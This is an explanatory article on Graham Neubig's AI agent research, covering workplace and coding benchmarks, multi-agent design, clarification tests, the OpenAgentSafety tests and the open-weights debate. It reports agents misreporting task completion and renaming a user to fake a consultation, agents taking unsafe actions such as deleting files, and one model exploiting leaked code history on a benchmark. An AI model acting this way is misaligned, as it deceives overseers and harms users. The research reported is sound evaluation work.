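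The agents did better at programming than at administration and finance, although many people would find the programming harder. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because developers have concentrated on coding, which has prominent benchmarks and plenty of public training data, whereas companies keep their office records private. The agents had the most trouble with chat and the online office software. In one task an agent asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, received a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Other attempts ended because the agent could not close a welcome message that covered the page.

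Another agent could not find the person it needed to ask, so it gave a different user that person's name. This is worse than an ordinary failure, because someone checking the chat record could believe that the right person had been consulted. The agent would have been more useful if it had reported that it was stuck.

The researchers did not measure how well people do on the same tasks, so the scores cannot be compared with human performance. The tasks are mostly well defined, and none involve open-ended product design. Xu and colleagues warn against using the results to predict whether a whole job will be automated.

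### One agent or a team

Developers can give a task to one agent or divide it among several specialised ones. Neubig argued in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* for trying a single agent first. His example of a multi-agent system is CodeR, which fixes software bugs. A manager agent writes the plan, and other agents reproduce the bug, find the faulty files, edit them and verify the result.

Neubig sees three difficulties with teams of specialised agents. The fixed division of labour may not suit the problem. For example, a verifier agent may need to search for other faulty files but lack the tools to do so. Information gets lost when one agent passes only a summary to the next. A team also needs more code and prompts, which someone has to maintain. His alternative is one strong model with a few general tools and the combined instructions of all the specialists. This makes prompts longer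 and more expensive, and too much material can distract a model, but he expected both problems to shrink. He still favours several agents when one of them has access to privileged information or when they act for different people.

Some results support him. On *TheAgentCompany*, OpenHands completed 8.6% of the tasks with GPT-4o, while OWL RolePlay, a team of agents using the same model, completed 4.0%. OWL's main agent handed web tasks to a browsing agent that often ran out of steps, and the next attempt often failed to resume where the last had stopped. The systems also differed in other ways, including how they read web pages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a team. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Neubig co-wrote, extended the single-agent approach with a search engine and a viewer for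 different file types. Cognition also avoids teams of agents, according to jxnl.co's *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), partly because current models lack the skills for real collaboration.

The strongest evidence for teams comes from another paper Neubig co-wrote, *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng, 2026). It describes CAID, a team of agents built on OpenHands for work that takes hours. A manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on others and assigns the independent parts to engineer agents. Each engineer edits its own copy of the code and runs tests. The manager then merges the finished work, resolves conflicts and revises the plan. CAID beat a single agent by 14.3 percentage points at building software libraries from scratch and by 26.7 points at reproducing research papers. Giving the single agent more steps did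 not close the gap, because after a while it revisited old decisions or broke code that had worked. Performance dropped sharply when the engineers shared one copy of the code.

CAID avoids much of what Neubig had criticised. The manager can change the plan, and the engineers exchange code instead of summaries. Its advantage also depends on the task having parts that can be worked on independently, and adding more engineers than there were such parts helped little.

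Next Gen Operator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system* (2026) reports a contrary result from Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela at Stanford. With the same computing budget, their single agent matched or beat a team of agents, whose members mostly passed the same information around. The two findings are compatible if teams help mainly on long projects with separable parts. OpenHands now allows both arrangements. Its 2025 version includes a tool that lets an agent start other agents, run them in parallel and wait for their results.

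### Whether agents ask for missing information

Users often leave out details that an agent needs. The honesty training described earlier teaches a model to decline a question it cannot answer, but an agent can often ask the user for the missing details. In his December 2024 talk, Neubig said that agents were bad at this, asking for help when they did not need it and failing to ask when they did. He said his group was preparing a test with deliberately vague software issues.

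Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) published that test in *Ambig-SWE*. They had GPT-4o write a shorter version of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out details such as error messages and code. Agents were given the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version and a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the full issue and the locations of the files to change. If asked for anything else, it replied that it did not have the information.

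When the instructions required the agent to ask questions, every model solved significantly more issues than it did with only the short version of the issue, with relative gains of up to 74%. The answers did not fully replace a good description, however. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

A separate experiment tested whether models ask for clarification only when they need it. It mixed full and short issues and varied the instructions, from a neutral note that the agent could ask if anything was unclear to a statement that asking questions was critical to success. In the table, "needless" is the share of full issues on which the agent asked a question, and "missed" is the share of short issues on which it did not.

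| Model | Neutral: needless / missed | Strong: needless / missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 6% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 31% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 93% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

These results support the second half of Neubig's remark better than the first. Under neutral instructions, most models' main fault was failing to ask when they needed to, and three of the six never asked a needless question. When encouraged more strongly to ask, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama asked more often whether or not they needed to. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved at both asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones. Qwen 3 Coder, a strong programming model, never asked a question, so skill at coding does not guarantee the ability to judge when to ask.

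The models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions about things they could not find out themselves. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, averaged six questions. It sometimes asked where the relevant files were and then searched for them anyway.

The test probably makes missing information easier to notice than it is in practice, because the shortened issues were missing more technical detail than vague issues from real users. The simulated user may also be more cooperative than a real one. But the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that discovered a gap later got no credit. *Asking What Matters* (2026) extends this work by measuring which kinds of information contribute most to solving a software task and using the results to train models to ask better questions.

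### Tests of unsafe behaviour

An agent may have all the information it needs and still do harm. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, with Neubig among the authors, tested this with 356 tasks. The agents ran on OpenHands and used a real command line, file system and browser, inside a sandbox with copies of workplace websites. The tasks cover eight kinds of risk:

- breaches of computer security
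- loss or corruption of data
- breaches of privacy
- unsafe code
- financial loss
- malicious content
- breaking the law
- harmful decisions

In some tasks, the user means well but the easiest solution is unsafe, such as deleting critical system files to free disk space. In others, the user means well but the agent, while carrying out the request, meets a simulated colleague or customer who tries to manipulate it. In the rest, the user is hostile and asks for something harmful, so the right response may be to refuse.

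A program written for each task checks whether harm occurred, such as whether a protected file is gone. GPT-4.1 also reads the agent's reasoning and actions and counts unsafe attempts, including failed ones. The rates from both checks exclude tasks in which the agent never reached the dangerous point, often because it could not navigate a website or log in. The table gives the results for all seven models.

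| Model | Unsafe, judged by GPT-4.1 | Unsafe, checked by program | Never reached the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 45.0% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 43.3% |

The headline range, from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini, comes from GPT-4.1's judgments. The programs produce a very different ranking, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 caused actual harm most often. This may be because more capable agents complete more of the unsafe actions they start, in which case better models could do more damage even while attempting fewer such actions. Neither method is sufficient alone, because the programs miss failed attempts and harmful text, and GPT-4.1 sometimes overlooked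 real damage, especially in tasks involving passwords and other credentials.

The range also depends on which models the paper includes. One passage still refers to five models, which suggests that an earlier version left out the two newest, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Without them, the range would start at 51%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These percentages measure how often agents acted unsafely when they met a danger, not how often they cause harm in ordinary use. The researchers designed every task to contain a danger and excluded the cases in which the agent never met it. Over all 356 tasks, the rate of unsafe behavior as judged by GPT-4.1 would be about 30% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 41% for o3-mini. A user whose requests rarely involve such dangers would see far fewer unsafe actions, though a user under deliberate attack might not. The researchers wrote 80 of the tasks by hand and had GPT-4o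 produce variations on them, so the tasks are less varied than their number suggests, and small differences between models mean little.

The test is more informative about when agents fail. Many unsafe actions followed requests that looked harmless but had an easy, dangerous solution, so filtering out hostile users would not prevent them. Agents also took steps that were safe individually but harmful in combination, which a safeguard that rates one action at a time could miss.

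## Neubig's public views on open source, agent ability and risk, 2024 to 2026

Neubig has explained in talks, interviews and blog posts why he wants agents like these to be open. He argues for openness in both agent frameworks and the language models that run in them, and the evidence is different for each.

### The case for openness

Neubig ended the December 2024 talk that Latent Space published with an appeal to make powerful agents accessible. He said they should be affordable and should not widen differences in power between people. Ideally, they would help people do well at things they could not do before. He sees open source as one way to achieve this and cheap or subsidised services as another. His example was the language-learning app Duolingo, whose paying users in the United States fund free lessons in South America.

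In an April 2025 interview on the podcast *Practical AI*, Neubig said that developers should help shape a technology that will change their work. He also argued that open agent frameworks do not have to lag behind closed ones, because academics contribute to them. OpenHands' results at the end of 2024 give this some support. The agent ranked first on the full SWE-bench, solving 29% of the issues. On the smaller SWE-bench Verified, it solved 53%, behind Amazon's agent and some others.

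OpenHands was open software, but Neubig ran all his demonstrations in the talk on Anthropic's Claude, a closed model that he considered the best for agents. He ranked other closed models next and described open ones as "a little bit behind that". He asked the researchers in the audience to train strong, cheap open models for coding.

In the *Practical AI* interview, Neubig gave cost, customisation and independence from closed providers as his reasons for training open models. His company made similar arguments in July 2026 in *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap*, a post signed "OpenHands Team". An agent can read hundreds of thousands of tokens to fix one issue, so heavy users can save a lot with a cheaper open model. An organisation that runs the model on its own computers also keeps its code there, and can train the model on its internal software. The company concedes that self-hosting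 usually doesn't save money below a certain volume, and that users who self-host must maintain the system themselves.

Neubig has a commercial interest in this argument. He co-founded OpenHands with Robert Brennan and Xingyao Wang, according to the investment firm Madrona's *Our Investment in OpenHands*. The company sells an enterprise product that works with models from many providers, so it benefits when customers don't want to depend on a single provider. The July post ends by promoting that product. The company's interest is mainly in having many good models to choose from, whether open or closed.

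### Open and closed models on the OpenHands Index

OpenHands (2026) launched a public ranking of language models, the OpenHands Index, in January 2026. Neubig leads the project. Every model runs in the OpenHands framework on five kinds of task, which the company chose after studying how customers use its cloud service:

- fixing reported issues, with SWE-bench Verified
- building software from scratch, with Commit0
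- improving the visible part of web applications, with a filtered version of SWE-bench Multimodal
- writing tests that reproduce a bug, with SWT-Bench
- finding information, with GAIA

The overall score is the plain average of the five results, so it may be a poor guide for a user who only fixes bugs. The Index also records each model's running cost and time.

Claude Opus 4.5 led at the launch, with GPT-5.2-Codex close behind. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the strongest open model, and the company praised how well it built software from scratch. Claude led several rivals by a small margin on issue fixing alone, but by a much larger one across all five kinds of task. Open models were generally slower. The company suggested that closed providers may run their models more efficiently, but it had mostly tested the open ones on standard hardware.

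Three weeks later, Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reported a flaw in Commit0. This benchmark takes an existing software project, removes most of its code and asks the agent to write the missing parts. The test setup had included the project's full version history, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Ziqian Zhong, Shashwat Saxena and Aditi Raghunathan, discovered this with Hodoscope, a tool that groups similar agent actions and highlights those peculiar to one model. They could do so because OpenHands publishes a full record of every run. The company removed the history and ran the tests again:

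| Model | Weights | Commit0 score before | Commit0 score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Closed | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Open | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Open | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Open | 18.8% | 6.2% |

MiniMax-M2.5 had seemed to be 12.5 points behind GPT-5.2-Codex, but the corrected gap was 31.2 points. The error had added about six points to MiniMax-M2.5's overall average.

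Neubig took the smaller drops as a sign that other models had used the history too, but the evidence for that is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the test apparently had 16 tasks. A drop of 12.5 points then means two fewer solved, which could easily be chance variation between runs. MiniMax-M2.5 took almost four times as long once it had to write the code itself, while DeepSeek-V3.2 became faster.

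Neubig blamed the test setup, not MiniMax-M2.5, for the problem. That is fair as far as the ranking goes, since programmers often consult a project's history. But someone who asked an agent for new code would want to know if it had copied the old code.

The latest official scores are in the company's 2 June 2026 snapshot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The table shows seven of the top fifteen models.

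| Model | Weights | Release date | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 28 May 2026 | 71.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 23 April 2026 | 65.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 24 November 2025 | 60.58 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Closed | 18 December 2025 | 58.28 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 7 April 2026 | 58.24 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 57.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 15 January 2026 | 56.98 |

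The best open model was 13.6 points behind the best closed one. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. GLM-5.1 scored about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, but it still trailed Claude Opus 4.5. Both open models in the table scored slightly above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small differences mean little here, partly because the company tested the models with different versions of its framework.

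The Index supports Neubig's argument about cost more clearly. About three months after the launch, Michelini and Neubig described DeepSeek-V3.2 in *The OpenHands Index* as very solid at a tenth of Claude's price. GLM-5.1 came close to the top in front-end work, where open models had struggled. In an interview for TFiR's *Which LLM Wins at Real Coding*, Neubig called MiniMax's new open model "kind of comparable" with Claude Sonnet at about a tenth of the price. The comparison seems generous, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 53.00 in the June snapshot, while no MiniMax model reached the top fifteen, where the lowest score was 49.18.

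By July, the gap had almost disappeared on SWE-bench Verified. Kimi K3 solved 93.4% of the tasks, compared with 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures that OpenHands took from the independent tester Vals AI. OpenHands wrote that Kimi K3 was ahead of every closed model except Claude Fable 5, but its table also shows GPT-5.6 Sol ahead. Kimi K3 was slower than GPT-5.6 Sol, averaging 619 seconds per task to the latter's 182. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3, had promised to release the model's weights on 27 July.

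On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the best open model, GLM-5.2, solved 62.1%, while Claude Fable 5 solved 80.0%. The gap is mostly Claude's lead over other models in general, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 64.6%. Kimi K3 had no published score on that test. The near tie on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that open models have caught up in general, because a benchmark can't show how far apart strong models are once most of them solve over 90% of it.

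Open weights also do not make a model accessible to everyone. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. Most people would have to use it through a hosting service, so they could not keep their data on their own machines. They could still gain from competition between hosts, which is closer to the affordability Neubig asked for in 2024.

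None of these results test his claim about frameworks. The Index runs every model in OpenHands, so there is no comparison with a closed framework, which might get better results from the same model. Companies such as Anthropic develop their models and coding tools together and, as OpenHands acknowledges, tune each to the other. Academic contributions may not make up for that advantage.

### How much of his own work agents do

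In December 2024, Neubig said he used coding agents five to ten times a day. He said they solved 30 to 40% of the tasks in his own projects without help, and with feedback could complete 80 to 90% without his opening a code editor. When an audience member asked why the 30 to 40% figure was lower than OpenHands' score on SWE-bench Verified, he replied that the benchmark uses popular projects whose code was in the models' training data, and that some models had seen the individual issues. He thought this raised the scores a little.

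By April 2025, the agent had made more commits (saved sets of changes) to its own code than any other contributor, with 209 in three months. The next contributor had made 142. Commits vary in size and difficulty, so the count does not show that the agent did most of the work. Neubig told Business Insider the same month that agents were not replacing all tasks. In a July 2026 post, he wrote that OpenHands does most of his work.

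These statements describe a large change in about a year and a half, but they come from an expert who helped build the product and knows how to instruct it. In 2026 he gave no success rate to compare with the earlier 30 to 40%. An agent can also do most of someone's work while still needing a lot of supervision.

Neubig increasingly talks about supervising agents. In 2024 he expected that letting people check the work of very good but imperfect agents would be a big challenge. In 2026 he told TFiR that "Code is cheap now, it never was before," but that good code still costs money because someone has to check that it works, meets the requirements and will not be hard to maintain. He also said that Claude models sometimes stop before following all their instructions, while OpenAI's Codex models tend to continue until they finish. OpenHands is training models to predict whether developers will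 keep new code in a project or soon replace it.

### His 2024 forecasts

In the December 2024 talk, Neubig said he did not like making predictions, but he made several. He expected every major developer to be training its models as agents by mid-2025, and the models to be much better agents within six months. The models did improve in that time. OpenHands solved 53% of SWE-bench Verified when he spoke, and 68% with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

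He also expected prices to fall and smaller models to become competitive. Cheap models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax did become useful, and when the Index launched, Google's small Gemini 3 Flash scored higher on average than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. But the best agents remained expensive. In the TFiR interview, Neubig said cost was the only problem with Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on the Index. His forecast was right for users who can accept somewhat weaker results.

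Neubig also predicted that other models would soon catch up with Claude in following instructions and recovering from errors. Many have probably passed the Claude of 2024, but Claude has improved too. In 2026, Michelini and Neubig found it "consistently a few months ahead of the trend", with GPT models next.

He was right that benchmarks would start to saturate and that researchers would need harder ones. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen to 96.2% by July 2026. His Index still includes that benchmark, though it now does little to distinguish the strongest models.

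His forecast that progress would speed up because "agents are building agents" is harder to score. OpenHands' commit count shows that agents contribute to their own software, but not how much faster the software improved as a result. The Index covers too short a period to help. Claude Opus gained 6.1 points between the November and February versions, 1.5 by April and 3.7 by late May, with no steady acceleration. OpenHands also changed its framework during that time. Neubig did not say how he would measure the speed of progress.

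For 2026 he made no forecast. He remarked only that he "didn't write AGI", or artificial general intelligence, on his slide.

### Risk and the argument over open weights

Neubig's safety work is about how agents behave in use. Schmidt Sciences funds him and his Carnegie Mellon colleague Maarten Sap to build a simulation environment for studying the risks that arise when users, agents and tools interact. The funder has listed this work under two programme names with the same description, so the listings probably refer to one project. OpenAgentSafety, the test of unsafe agent behaviour that Neubig co-wrote, closely fits that description.

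Neubig seems to have made no public statement on the misuse of AI, the dangers of releasing open weights, regulation, a pause in development or catastrophic risk, and his views on these questions cannot be inferred from his support for open source. The closest remark in his 2024 talk was a practical point about agents that try several approaches and go back when one fails. He said that changes to code are easy to undo, but an accidental order on Amazon is not.

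The main security argument against open models is that a release cannot be reversed. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The provider of a closed model can block a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have downloaded.

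Recent tests make this concern more pressing. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a September report by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team on GLM-5.3, the successor to the open-weight GLM-5.2. In a test of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 performed below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview but succeeded in some cases, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it competes with open models, but the finding is consistent with OpenHands' own figures, which show the gap between open and closed models narrowing. As open models get closer to the best closed ones, they become more useful both to the people Neubig wants to help and to attackers.

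The argument applies much less to open frameworks. When a framework such as OpenHands runs a closed model, the provider can still refuse requests and watch for abuse. Someone could therefore accept Neubig's case for open frameworks and still oppose the release of the most capable models.

US policy on open-weight models became a public dispute in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, describes a letter that the chip maker Nvidia organised against possible US limits on these models. OpenAI and Google signed it some days after it was published, and Anthropic did not. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick argues that it wants to prohibit what makes these models good.

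Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks that self-interest on all sides has made this debate shallow. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. He also sees them as a way to limit the concentration of power and protect privacy, which is close to Neubig's concern about unequal access. But he accepts that the security and safety objections have some merit. He writes that the safeguards on closed models can fail but still make misuse harder, and that a company that controls its model can be held responsible when the model causes harm.

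Artzi also raises a problem for the hope that open models will succeed in the same way as open software. Volunteers can contribute to software with little more than their time, but training a large model requires expensive hardware and energy. Academic contributions can therefore help an open framework keep up, as Neubig argues, but they may not cover the cost of training an open model to run in it. If open developers train their models on the outputs of closed ones, as some critics allege, they also rely on spending by the companies they compete with.

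Much of the money for open models may come from China. Artzi suspects that state support helps the Chinese laboratories that release them, although he stresses that outsiders cannot tell how much. OpenHands noted in July that nearly every open model near the frontier had come from a Chinese laboratory until the US company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling. US federal and state governments had already restricted DeepSeek on their systems. Some users who wanted independence from closed American providers have therefore relied on Chinese models that the users' own government may restrict. Inkling is an American alternative, but it solved 54.3% of SWE-bench Pro, almost eight percentage points less than GLM-5.2.
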